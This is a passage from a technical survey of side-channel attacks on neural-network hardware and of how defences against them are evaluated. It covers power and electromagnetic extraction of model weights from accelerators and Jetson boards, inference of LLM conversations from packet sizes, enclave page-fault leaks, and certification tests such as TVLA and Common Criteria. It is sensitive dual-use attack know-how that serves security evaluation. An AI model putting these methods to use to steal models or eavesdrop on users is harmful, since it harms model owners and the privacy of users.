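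The attacker in the hardware test was also weaker than necessary. The researchers trained its models only on exact Hamming weights, not on images from the sensor. Training on measured images was impractical because measuring all 1.28 million photographs at 33 minutes each would take about 80 years. The researchers could instead have added artificial noise to the training images, a technique that helped Kim and colleagues' attacks on encryption chips. They also did not run the retrained models on the measured images.

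Two further tests would help explain why the results differ. Running the models on exact Hamming weights of the same six images would show whether these images happened to suit the defence. Running the retrained models on the measured images would show how much of the drop came from using an attacker who did not expect the defence.

### How realistic the two tests were

The hardware test helped the attacker in several ways. Etim and colleagues modified the victim's circuit to draw extra power according to each pixel's Hamming weight. This builds the assumed leakage model into the chip, so the experiment is weak evidence that an unmodified classifier leaks in the same way, although they say the change only strengthens an existing leak.

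They also ran the victim at 25 MHz, while cloud accelerators typically run at 100 to 300 MHz. A slower clock gives the sensor more time to read each operation. They describe the slow clock as standard practice and attribute speeds of 1 to 5 MHz to Moini and colleagues, but that group's 2020 paper lists 50 to 120 MHz. Attacks on faster circuits are therefore possible, at least for simple images that the victim processes thousands of times.

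The victim's circuit contained only one filter from the first layer of a classifier, and only the sensor ran alongside it. A complete network would add power use unrelated to the pixels. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, warns that many studies use simplified accelerators. His thesis includes an attack, developed with colleagues, on a complete small network running at 50 MHz. They trained the attack on measurements from one board and used it on another. In a test with 10,000 handwritten digits, a classifier recognised up to 96.4% of the recovered images, compared with 98.7% of the originals. For small greyscale pictures of clothing, it recognised at most 65% of the recovered images, compared with 88% of the originals.

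An attacker can therefore recover simple images without isolating one layer, but Meyers's results don't show that the same attack would work on detailed colour photographs. Even with the extra power, the slow clock and the isolated layer, Etim and colleagues' attacker was right in only 16 of 42 cases when there was no defence. On a more realistic chip, the attack might fail more often, and the defence might appear to work better.

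The noise-free test has the opposite problem, because no sensor in the study delivered exact Hamming weights. A second attack shows how inexact the measurements were. Etim and colleagues tried to redraw five photographs from the sensor's readings, and the results averaged 0.42 on a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical. Shrinking the photographs to the sensor's resolution and enlarging them again gave 0.78, so low resolution explains only part of the loss. In simple test patterns, the sensor captured large shapes well but blurred fine checkerboards and turned smooth gradients into bands.

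The software attacker also received more detail than a noise-free version of the chip's trace would contain. It read the Hamming weight of every pixel in each colour channel separately. The sensor gave only one value for each 3 × 3 window of pixels, because the circuit multiplies nine pixels by their weights and adds the products. When the circuit processed all three colours at once, that value combined 27 numbers. A noise-free simulation of this chip should keep this mixing, just as it should keep the power drawn by parallel units.

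This extra information makes the noise-free test more conservative. Any protection the table gives a real chip comes from noise and the mixing of pixels, both of which were there before the defence.

### Better substitution tables

Etim and colleagues propose reversing the rule, so that the table makes large changes to the Hamming weight and small changes to brightness. For example, it would replace 128 with 127, which changes the brightness by one level and the Hamming weight by six. At budget 30, the reversed rule would on average change brightness by 15.6 levels instead of 29.0, and the Hamming weight by 3.5 instead of 1.0. The victim should lose less accuracy, and an attacker who does not expect the defence should find the images harder to recognise. Etim and colleagues have not yet tested the reversed rule.

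Retraining could still defeat the new table. If the table replaces each value with the one whose Hamming weight differs most, 127 becomes 128 and 128 becomes 127. The attacker then reads a Hamming weight of 1 instead of 7 for an original 127, and 7 instead of 1 for an original 128, and can tell the two values apart as easily as before. Against an attacker who knows the table, the size of the change matters less than how much the new Hamming weight reveals about the original pixel.

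*Privacy Blur* (2025), a study of ways to hide private details in photographs, makes a similar distinction between blurring and pixelisation. An attacker can reverse blurring because it keeps almost all the information about a face. Pixelisation replaces each block of pixels with a single colour, which destroys information if the blocks are large enough.

The researchers conclude that a defence must be random or depend on the input to resist retraining. As a step in this direction, they added an artificial shadow to two images, but two of the seven models still recognised the first image and three recognised the second. They also suggest a comparison with AIAShield, a defence from *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) that adds calculated noise to the power supply.

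However, a fixed table can be enough against an attacker who reads only the Hamming weights of pixels. Every brightness value is within 15 levels of a value with Hamming weight 4, so a table could replace each pixel with the nearest such value. This would change brightness by 2.2 levels on average, less than a tenth of the change made by the tested table at budget 30. The attacker would read 4 for every pixel of every image, so retraining would not help.

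This table would pass the noise-free test perfectly but might still fail on a real chip. Two values with a Hamming weight of 4 can differ in all 8 bits, as 00001111 and 11110000 do, so the Hamming distance between successive pixels would still reveal something about the image. The classifier also subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel before the first multiplication, which would make the Hamming weights vary again. The products and running sums that follow would also have Hamming weights that depend on the pixels. A noise-free test of this table would therefore need a leakage model that covers these later steps as well as the pixels.

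## What the assumption costs in realism

A noise-free attacker is more realistic for some side channels than for others. An observer can read packet sizes almost exactly, but a probe next to a busy graphics processor picks up so much noise that researchers have needed millions of traces to recover a small part of a neural network. A noise-free test removes this difference, so it can make an attack look practical when nobody could carry it out.

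### Noise-free attacks on whole networks

Most of the attacks on weights described so far recover only a few weights or one or two layers. Qaiss and colleagues asked how many noise-free traces it takes to copy a complete, trained, undefended network. They simulated CPA on three image classifiers that use 16-bit floating-point numbers. For comparison, they ran a similar attack on AES, the standard encryption cipher.

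| Target | Layers attacked | Size of the secret | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | 1 | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier | 8 | About 550,000 weights | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the network figures are for making a copy that classifies images about as accurately as the original. The network figures also assume the Hamming-distance leakage model. With Hamming weights, copying the small classifier took 20,000 traces instead of 5,000. Exact recovery of a network is much harder, and 150,000 traces were not enough even for the small classifier.

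Depth seems to matter more than size. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, and ten times as many traces did not produce a full copy. That attempt took about 2,400 hours on a graphics card, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. Within VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. It must slow in later layers, because doubling at every layer would bring the eleventh to about 256,000 traces, and 20,000 were enough for all of VGG-11.

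ResNet-18 had no defence, so if the attack already failed on it, the same failure after an evaluator added a defence would be no evidence that the defence worked. Even with noise-free traces, the evaluator first has to show that the attack succeeds on the undefended network.

### Why exact readings are not enough

AES passes each byte that depends on the key through a fixed scrambling table, so a guess at the key that is wrong by a single bit predicts very different readings, and a few traces are enough to reject it. Neural networks only multiply and add, so a weight that is slightly wrong predicts almost the same readings as the right one.

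Rounding can make the attacker's predictions for two candidate weights identical. The gap between neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers grows with their size, from about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1 to about 0.008 between 8 and 16. Suppose the running sum is 8, the next input is 1, and the attacker is choosing between a weight of 0.5 and its neighbour, 0.5005. The exact sums are 8.5 and 8.5005, but the chip rounds both to 8.5. The register holds the same bits in both cases, so neither the Hamming weight nor the Hamming distance can separate the two candidates on this run.

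Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision. The right weight and its closest rival collided in about 25% of runs for a neuron's first weight, where nothing has yet been added up, and in about 50% for the second. The rate approached 100% for weights late in a long sum, because the running sum tends to grow while the products stay small. Adding a product smaller than about a thousandth of the running sum usually changes nothing. The attacker has to wait for a run in which the sum is small or close to a rounding boundary, so the last few errors take many traces to remove.

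A second difficulty is that the data become less varied deeper in the network. This matters because CPA compares runs with different inputs. A classifier gradually discards information that does not help it tell the classes apart, and its activation functions turn negative values into zeros. If the chip multiplies a weight by zero on nearly every run, that weight has almost no effect on the traces, even if they contain no noise.

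This is why the VGG-11 attack described earlier worked only after the attacker could choose a different image position for each weight. At one position the input may be zero in almost every run, while at another it takes thousands of values. The attacker can calculate these inputs from the layers already recovered. In fully connected layers the attacker has no such choice, because each weight has only one input. The attack got many of VGG-11's weights wrong in one of those layers, but the copy still worked because a weight has no effect when its input is always zero.

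The choice of network and inputs also affects how well an attack works. Earlier studies often attacked networks with random, untrained weights and fed them random inputs. When Qaiss and colleagues attacked two kinds of untrained network using 10,000 traces, they got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. In one kind the values grew too large for the number format, and in the other they shrank towards zero. Random inputs also made a trained network harder to attack than real photographs did. An evaluator who tests a defence on an untrained network may therefore credit the defence with attack failures that the network itself caused.

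### Why a copy with errors still works

An attacker who confuses a weight with its neighbour is wrong by at most about 0.1%, and most such errors soon disappear. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step, rounding made the running sum identical to the original within a few more additions in more than 80% of cases. The activation function removes other errors by turning both the correct negative number and the slightly wrong one into zero.

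This result is more favourable to the attacker than the simulation in the survey by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, where small errors built up from layer to layer. That simulation added random errors to all the weights, whereas the errors from a real CPA attack are mostly single rounding steps. Both results show that large errors are damaging. In the new simulation, the copies made with 6,000 and 7,000 traces were clearly worse than the one made with 5,000, because the attack had reversed the signs of all the weights for one class. An attacker can find this mistake with a few labelled images, since the copy always gets that class wrong, and correct it by reversing the signs again.

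With 5,000 Hamming-distance traces or 20,000 Hamming-weight traces, adversarial examples made on the imperfect copy fooled the original about as often as examples made on the original itself.

Even an incomplete copy is useful to an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers that the attack had recovered and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they kept, the fewer training images they needed to match the original's accuracy, and the more often adversarial examples transferred. A test that counts only complete copies as successes would not measure this benefit.

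### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated traces of the small classifier. They measured the noise by its standard deviation, σ, on a scale where each changed bit adds 1 to the reading. For a random 16-bit value, the useful part of the reading has a standard deviation of 2, so noise with σ = 4 varies twice as much.

| Noise (σ) | Traces needed for a working copy |
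|---|---|
| 0 | About 5,000 |
| 4 | About 200,000 |
| 8 | About 400,000 |
| 16 | More than 800,000 |

Even the lowest of these noise levels multiplied the number of traces by 40. Choosing the best position for each weight also helped here, but real devices are far noisier.

To find out how noisy real measurements are, Qaiss and colleagues used the best-known attack on the weights in a graphics processor, which Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) describe in *BarraCUDA*. The two papers share three authors. Nobody had recorded the noise level in the original measurements, so Qaiss and colleagues estimated it by simulating the same experiment at different noise levels and looking for the one that gave a similar success rate. With σ = 850 and 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 85.76% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76.39% of the 288 in the second.

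The original experiment was easier for the attacker because its network was untrained and the attacker always knew the true earlier weights. Qaiss and colleagues repeated the simulation with a trained network and real images, and made the attacker build on its own guesses. With the same noise and number of traces, the attacker recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights (about 293) and 1.74% of the second's (about 5). Because several conditions changed at once, the experiment cannot show which of them reduced recovery the most.

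A rough calculation shows how far this is from copying a network. Reducing σ from 850 to 4 by averaging would take about 45,000 repeats of every run. The small classifier needed 200,000 different runs at σ = 4, which makes about 9 billion traces, compared with only 5,000 in the noise-free simulation. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the BarraCUDA researchers recorded around 15 million traces in 10 days. At that pace, 9 billion would take over 16 years.

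The value of 850 is an estimate for one laboratory's probe and one type of chip. It also includes the effects of every other difference between the simulation and the real measurements, such as misaligned traces. It is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but not a property of graphics processors in general.

### Measurements on graphics processors

BarraCUDA targeted the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small Nvidia boards for cameras, drones and robots. Horvath and colleagues removed the heatsinks, held an electromagnetic probe next to the capacitors that supply the chip, and used a second, identical board to learn when each weight leaks. The network was a version of EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of parameters.

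The reported attack on the Jetson Nano, where the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. Some of these took up to 20 million traces. Recording the traces took 10 days, and aligning them took another day or two. The calculation then took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one graphics card, although an attacker could divide the work among many cards.

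The Orin Nano used 8-bit whole numbers, and an average of 300,000 traces per weight was enough. But the chip adds up four products in a single step, so from the second layer on, the attacker has to guess four weights at once, with about 4 billion possible combinations. Horvath and colleagues therefore stopped after the first layer. They think they couldn't copy the whole model themselves, but that a company or a government with enough computers could.

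*Kraken*, a follow-up by Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, which large models use for most of their multiplications. These units do more work in parallel, which would normally hide the signal. But the chip multiplies one weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the attacker predicts the total number of bit changes in all 16 results instead of treating 15 of them as noise. Because the same weight is also used at other moments in the trace, the attacker can combine readings from two or three of those moments.

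With these changes, Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They give the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and one weight took only about 10,000. They compare this with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA also averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on this board. It is fairer to conclude that Kraken matched or moderately improved on that average against a harder target, with the chip running at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

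The attacker also had to set three of every four inputs to zero, so that each result depended on a single weight. This would not work on a language model, because the user types words and the model looks up the corresponding numbers in its own table.

Kraken includes a first attempt to attack a language model from a distance. The researchers placed an antenna 1 metre from a desktop graphics card, with a pane of glass in between, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They assumed the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth. In three tests, each using 2 million recordings, the attack ranked the correct value first, fifth and twelfth out of 5,106 candidates. This shows that information about the weights reaches the antenna, but Horvath and colleagues say exploiting this leakage is not yet practical.

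### A microcontroller that is almost noise-free

Noise is a much smaller obstacle on a simple chip, especially if the attacker looks for a stronger signal than a weight's Hamming weight. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack in which the attacker only determines whether a neuron is on (its sum is positive) or off (its sum is negative).

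The target was a constant-time activation function on a microcontroller. Like the constant-time code described earlier, it creates a pattern of all 0s or all 1s, here 32 bits long and set by the sign of the sum. The attack identified the state correctly from one electromagnetic trace 85.9% of the time. The attack did not need a second device, because a clustering program could sort the traces into two groups without labelled examples.

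The attacker searches for an input at which the neuron is just about to switch on. They start with one input that leaves the neuron on and another that leaves it off, test the point halfway between them, keep the half in which the switch happens, and repeat. Each switching point gives one linear equation for the neuron's weights, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for the weights.

One search takes about 40 readings, and a single wrong reading can ruin it. At 85.9% accuracy per reading, only about 0.2% of searches would succeed (0.859^40 ≈ 0.002). Taking a majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each reading to 99.9%, and about 96% of searches then succeed. The vote works this well only if errors on repeated traces are independent. If a particular neuron's state is hard to read every time, repeating the measurement helps less.

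For the complete extraction, the researchers assumed that every reading was correct, a form of perfect leakage, instead of using real readings. They copied several networks this way. The copy of a shortened MobileNet with 5,234 parameters agreed with the original on 88.4% of test images, and the copy of a network with 1.7 million parameters agreed on 93.2%.

Here the assumption understates the number of traces an attacker needs by a known and modest factor. Copying MobileNet took about 400,000 queries, so a real attacker, using 13 traces for each query, would need about 5 million traces. For the larger network, 67 million queries become about 870 million traces. Both totals leave out the few per cent of searches that would still fail, and the researchers have not yet tested a way of handling those errors. Even so, a factor of 13 is tiny compared with the difference between 5,000 and 9 billion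 traces for a graphics processor.

### Channels that are close to exact

For network traffic, an evaluator gives up very little realism by assuming noise-free readings. *NetEcho* shows how an observer can infer word lengths from packet sizes. DeepSeek's website adds 102 bytes to each token it sends, so a packet of 107 bytes contains a token of five characters. DeepSeek's API adds about 264 bytes per token and sometimes puts several tokens in one packet, so a packet of 804 bytes must hold three tokens with 12 characters in total. When the researchers sent DeepSeek the same question twice, the two traces were almost the same. They also reconstructed some of their traces from the text of the replies, much as an evaluator calculates noise-free power traces.

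Timing is less reliable. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the number of tokens that arrived together was not always reproducible, and a classifier using only this number chose the right one of ten medical topics 11.0% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With packet lengths it reached 73.0%. The same test on DeepSeek's website gave 98.2%. Most of this difference comes from how the two services pack their tokens, which a noise-free trace would reproduce, rather than from the observer's measurement errors.

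An attacker who reads the packets exactly is still far from knowing the exact conversation, because many different texts produce the same packet lengths. *NetEcho* used language models to reconstruct whole conversations and counted an attempt as successful if the result was at least 50% similar to the original. By that standard, 95% of attempts succeeded. The standard is generous, since for the medical conversations the attacker started with a similar conversation from its own collection, whose replies were already on average 86% similar in meaning to the victim's.

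Some attacks on enclaves are also nearly free of noise. An enclave is a protected area of memory that other software, including the operating system, cannot read. A company can use one to run its model on someone else's server. The operating system still manages the memory, which it divides into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. If it marks a page as missing, the processor stops and reports an error as soon as the enclave tries to use that page. A malicious operating system can mark all the pages this way and record each one the program tries to use, which produces a list with no measurement noise. This is called a controlled-channel attack, because the attacker controls the system that produces the trace.

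Suppose a language model in an enclave stores each token as 2,048 numbers of 2 bytes. Each entry in its table then fills exactly one page. If the entries line up with the pages, the operating system can tell which tokens the user typed from the list of pages read in a single run. It cannot learn the weights in an ordinary layer from this list, because the program reads the same pages whatever the weights are. A noise-free test is therefore realistic for the user's input here, provided that the leakage model is the list of pages. If the evaluator assumed that the operating system could also see Hamming weights, the test would be as unrealistic as for a graphics processor.

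### What an unrealistic attacker costs the designer

The most direct drawback of assuming noise-free traces is false alarms. A noise-free simulation in which 5,000 traces are enough to copy a classifier suggests that anyone with a probe could steal the model from a camera in an afternoon. On the Jetson boards, the same attack would take years of recording with current methods. The model's owner might do better to worry about more ordinary threats, such as someone copying the model file.

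A false alarm can also lead a designer to add protection the product doesn't need. Horvath and colleagues warn that the slowdown from masking may be unacceptable for systems that have to react in real time. Ding and colleagues cited overheads of 127% for masking and 18% for shuffling. With those overheads, a camera that analyses 30 images a second would manage about 13 with masking and 25 with shuffling. For a drone that has to avoid obstacles, the slower camera may be more dangerous than the theft of its model.

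Defences that add less overhead may be enough when there is plenty of noise. BarraCUDA proposes one for 16-bit networks. Each neuron adds a constant, called a bias, to its sum. The chip normally adds the bias at the end, but it could start from the bias instead of from zero, with no extra work. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together. With about 35,000 candidates for each, the six-minute calculation would take about 147 days on the same graphics card. This would only delay a determined attacker, who could spread the work over many machines. In a noise-free test that ignores computing time, the change would appear to give no protection.

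A noise-free test can also rank defences wrongly. Suppose a chip handles a single secret bit, and a designer must choose between two defences. The first makes the chip process the real bit in only 10% of runs, chosen at random, and a random dummy bit in the rest. The second splits the bit into two shares by XOR masking. The table shows roughly how many traces a standard attack needs to guess the bit correctly 98% of the time, if each reading has independent noise.

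| Noise (σ) | Dummy bits in 90% of runs | Masking with two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 10 | 160,400 | 643,200 |

Without noise, one trace reveals both shares and therefore the secret, so dummy bits look far better than masking. At σ = 10, masking is four times as strong as dummy bits. The ranking reverses at about σ = 5 because the attacker has to multiply the two noisy shares, which makes the noise grow much faster than it does in a single reading. Anyone who used the noise-free row to choose a defence for a chip as noisy as a Jetson board would choose the weaker one.

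### Why noise is not a guarantee

However, the protection that noise provides can weaken when an attacker gets a better probe or more traces. An attacker who has bought the device can record it for months, and can analyse old recordings again when a better method appears.

Attack methods have improved quickly. Researchers could recover only the architecture of networks on graphics processors until BarraCUDA recovered weights, and Kraken then extended this to the Tensor Cores. Kraken's main improvement was a more accurate leakage model, which let attackers use part of what had been treated as noise as signal, without a quieter probe. An estimate of the noise therefore depends partly on how well the attacker understands the chip, and it can fall when that understanding improves.

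The attacker may also need less than the whole network. Many companies adapt an openly available language model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Horvath and colleagues point out that the attacker only has to recover the small set, because anyone can download the rest. The years of recording estimated for a complete copy do not apply to such a target.

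The estimate also depends heavily on measurement quality, because the number of traces needed grows with the square of the noise. A probe that picked up a tenth as much noise would reduce the 9 billion traces to 90 million. At the pace of the BarraCUDA recordings, collecting them would take about 60 days instead of 16 years.

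## How evaluation standards are set

An evaluation standard has to specify what the attacker knows, what equipment they own and how many traces they may collect. Otherwise, two laboratories could test the same chip and reach opposite verdicts. Cryptographers have developed several ways to specify the attacker for chips that hold secret keys, and researchers now use some of them for neural networks.

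| Approach | Question | What the attacker knows about the design |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage detection | Do the traces change when the data change? | Little or nothing |
| Common Criteria | How much effort does the best attack found take? | It varies, and needing secret documents counts as effort |
| Worst-case evaluation | How well can a fully informed attacker do? | Everything |
| Efficient-attacker framework | How little preparation does a successful attack need? | It varies |

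Certification tests of all these kinds work from measurements of a real device, so the noise stays in.

### Leakage detection and the t-test

In leakage detection, the evaluator records two groups of traces, for example one with a fixed input and one with random inputs, and checks whether they differ statistically, without trying to recover a secret. In *DL-LA*, Moos, Wegener and Moradi trace the best-known version to a 2011 workshop at NIST, the US standards institute. By then there were too many attacks for a laboratory to try them all, and if it missed one, it could wrongly report that a device was secure.

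This version, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), compares the two groups' averages at each moment of the trace using Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_0 - \bar{x}_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_0^2}{n_0} + \dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the groups' averages. The denominator is the difference that random variation alone would typically produce, given each group's standard deviation *s* and number of traces *n*. By the usual rule, a device fails if *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any moment.

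Suppose the true averages differ by 0.04 and each group has a standard deviation of 1. With 5,000 traces in each group, *t* is about 2.0 and the device will usually pass. With 50,000 in each group, *t* is about 6.3 and it will usually fail. If the evaluator then switches to a worse probe that doubles the standard deviation, *t* falls to 3.2 and the device will usually pass again, even though it leaks the same amount in all three cases.

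Even without noise, *t* does not measure security. On an undefended chip with two fixed inputs, all the noise-free traces within a group are identical, so both standard deviations are zero and any difference between the group means makes *t* infinite. The evaluator learns that the readings differ, but not how hard it would be to exploit that difference.

The threshold of 4.5 also gives false alarms on long traces. If the averages are equal, *t* passes the threshold at any given point about 7 times in a million. A trace with 100,000 independent points would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring points are usually correlated, which makes the real chance lower.

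### The international standard

ISO/IEC 17825 is the international standard for testing cryptographic devices against side-channel attacks. Saarinen's *Applicability of ISO Standard Side-Channel Leakage Tests to NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the 2016 edition set the threshold at 4.5 and the number of traces at 10,000 for security level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. Saarinen calls this statistically flawed because it ignored the false alarms that come from testing many points at once.

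A 2021 draft of the revision instead started from the smallest leak the test should find, measured as the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. It set this value at 0.04 for level 3 and 0.01 for level 4. The evaluator then calculates the number of traces and the threshold from the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed leaks.

By that measure, the old trace counts were far too small. A leak of 0.04 gives an average *t* of only 2.0 with 10,000 traces in total, and a leak of 0.01 gives only 1.6 with 100,000. Even raising the average to 4.5 would take about 51,000 traces for the larger leak and 810,000 for the smaller one.

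The current edition of ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) describes "push-button" tests that are repeatable and moderately priced. The tester treats the device as a closed box and does not adapt the test to countermeasures such as masking. The standard therefore offers only low to medium assurance. It also notes that the results depend on the equipment, and that attackers with more resources or more sophisticated methods may still succeed against a device that passed.

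The required tests cover only first-order attacks, which use the average reading at single moments. When masking splits a secret into two separate shares, an attacker has to combine readings of both, which is a second-order attack. A chip with this masking can therefore meet the standard even if a second-order attack would break it.

In the United States and Canada, the corresponding rules for devices and programs that handle keys are called FIPS 140-3. Saarinen expected their two highest security levels to use ISO/IEC 17825, but progress has been slow. NIST published a draft of its own test metrics, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021), and was still working on it in January 2025. Until NIST finishes, side-channel protections fall under general guidance on the "mitigation of other attacks". That guidance dates from May 2021, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3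 IG and RFG Announcements* lists no change to it up to September 2025.

### Leaks that the t-test misses

Low noise can make the t-test more misleading for a masked chip. Suppose a chip handles both shares of a secret bit at once, so the attacker reads their sum. If the secret is 0, the shares are equal and the sum is 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, they differ and the sum is 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so the t-test detects no difference however many traces are used, although a single exact reading reveals the secret. Moos and colleagues cite earlier work that found such false negatives on masked chips with very little noise.

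One remedy is to apply the t-test to each reading's squared distance from the average. This squared distance is 1 when the secret is 0, and 0 when the secret is 1. If the shares appear at different moments, the evaluator has to combine the right pair of readings, and a long trace contains billions of pairs.

Moos and colleagues train a neural network on labelled traces from two fixed inputs, letting it learn how to combine the points in a trace, and then use it to sort new traces by input. If it is right more often than guessing could explain, they conclude that the device leaks. The method gives one result for the whole trace, so it avoids the false alarms that come from testing each point separately. It needed fewer traces or gave a more confident result than the t-test in all nine of their experiments on a cipher, though they do not claim that it will always do better.

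Researchers have also used the t-test on neural networks. On Edge TPUs, Google's small accelerators for running them, shuffling cut the peak *t* from 312 to 101. Since *t* grows with the square root of the number of traces, an evaluator would need about 9.5 times as many traces to reach 312 again. Shuffling made the leak harder to detect, but about one five-hundredth of the traces used in the test would still have been enough to exceed the threshold of 4.5.

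The more sensitive test in *Beyond TVLA*, called the Anderson–Darling test, compares the whole distribution of readings in two groups instead of just the averages. The evaluator puts all 2*n* readings in order and counts how many of the lowest *i* come from the first group. If this count is *M*ᵢ, the statistic is

$$A^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2n-1}\frac{(2M_i - i)^2}{i\,(2n-i)}$$

If the groups have the same distribution, about half of the lowest *i* readings should come from each group, so every term stays small. In the example with two shares, the readings for a secret of 1 would all cluster in the middle, and the statistic would be large. Mikulec and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 11.18 gives the same false-alarm rate per point as a threshold of 4.5 does for *t*.

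They tested the first neuron of a digit classifier, with 25,000 traces in each group. The chip shuffled the neuron's 784 multiplications. In one representative comparison, *t* stayed below its threshold at all 108,300 points, while the new statistic passed its threshold at three. Three points alone are modest evidence, because chance would produce about 0.7 such points on average if the points were independent.

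The follow-up attack makes the finding more convincing. CPA ranked the correct exponent of one weight first, using 50,000 traces and two points that the new test had picked out. The attacker learned from this that the weight was between about 0.06 and 0.13 in size, but not its sign or exact value. The attacker had assumed that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5, which left only 14 possible exponents, so a random guess had a 7% chance of being right.

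One of the two points lies near the end of the trace, when the chip has finished adding. Shuffling changes the order of the additions but hardly affects the final sum, so the test may have found a leak that shuffling cannot hide.

### Common Criteria and the price of an attack

Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, requires the evaluator to attempt attacks. For smartcards, an expert group keeps a confidential list of the attacks to try. The evaluator scores each successful attack by the effort it took, and the easiest attack determines how strong an attacker the product can resist.

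*Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) sets out the points for smartcards. GlobalPlatform is an industry body that develops standards for secure chips.

| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, from under a day to over four months | 1 to 6 | 3 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
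| Number of devices needed | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | 1 to 7 | 2 to 8 |

Removing the chip's packaging and using test devices with known secrets add further points. If the easiest attack scores 15 or less, the product gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with "basic" potential, and 31 or more means it resists attackers with "high" potential. These figures come from version 1.2 of the rules. Version 2 now applies in the European Union, according to *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

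Smartcard evaluation takes account of the practical obstacles that a noise-free test removes. An evaluator can even rate an attack as "not practical" if nobody could finish it in a useful time. An attack that required recording traces from a Jetson board for 16 years would probably get this rating. A better probe could change the rating, so it reflects the attacks known at the time of the evaluation.

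Keeping a design secret can also raise a product's rating. For example, an attack that scores 18 when the design is public would score 9 points more, or 27, if the attacker needed the most closely guarded documents to find it. The product would then move up two bands, from "basic" to "moderate". Bronchain and Standaert (2020), in *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, object that a manufacturer who publishes a design may get a lower rating for the same chip. They add that secrecy prevents outside researchers from helping to improve certified products.

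O'Donoghue argues that the smartcard method fits other devices poorly. It concentrates on physical attacks, although remote attacks matter more for connected devices, and it hardly considers attacks with several parts. One attack on a Qualcomm phone processor combined four vulnerabilities, each worth only 6 to 8 points to find. An attacker stealing a neural network may also need to combine attacks, using one side channel to learn the architecture and another to measure the weights.

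Neural networks also resemble smartcards in that one successful attack can compromise a whole class of devices. Smartcards often share a secret key, although newer devices usually have their own keys, which limits the damage. If a manufacturer puts the same classifier in every camera, an attacker who extracts its weights from one camera has them for all the others.

### Worst-case evaluation

In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues recommend starting with the strongest attacker and then considering weaker ones. The strongest attacker has the source code or circuit design, chooses the inputs and keys, and can turn countermeasures off if the device allows it. This attacker sees the defence's random numbers while learning how the device leaks, but not during the final attack on an unknown key.

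The evaluator then removes these advantages one at a time and reports how much harder the attack becomes. Azouaoui and colleagues prefer this order because full knowledge is easier to define than what a "practical" attacker can do, which people disagree about and change their minds about over time.

Even an attacker with full knowledge has to measure the device with a real probe, so the traces contain noise. An evaluator can combine full knowledge with noise-free traces, and the strongest test of a defence would do so.

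### The protected AES from ANSSI

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, released the code of a protected version of the AES cipher so that researchers could study it. It runs on a common microcontroller, a Cortex-M4, and hides each secret byte *x* as

$$C = (r_m \otimes x) \oplus r_a$$

Here ⊗ is a form of multiplication for bytes and ⊕ is XOR. The chip draws a new multiplier *r*ₘ for each encryption and a separate additive mask *r*ₐ for each of the 16 bytes. It also processes the bytes in a shuffled order. In preliminary tests, ANSSI found no dependence on the data in up to 100,000 traces.

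Bronchain and Standaert recovered the full key from fewer than 2,000. They measured the chip with equipment worth a few thousand euros and used their knowledge of the code to deal with each defence separately:

1. Before each encryption, the chip prepares a table that depends on *r*ₘ. These memory accesses had a signal-to-noise ratio above 10, compared with about 0.1 for the main calculation, and revealed *r*ₘ completely.
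2. In one part of the cipher, shuffling had only four possible orders, so the attacker could try them all. Elsewhere, the chip leaked enough about the order for the attacker to recover it with high probability.
3. Only two-share XOR masking was left. A template attack that combined several readings gave partial information about each key byte.
4. A search program tried complete keys, starting with the most likely. The correct key was among the first 4.3 billion, few enough for a computer to check.

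Designers often expect that combining two defences will multiply the attacker's work. It still does in this attack, but each defence multiplies the work by a factor close to 1 because the attacker removes *r*ₘ and most of the shuffling.

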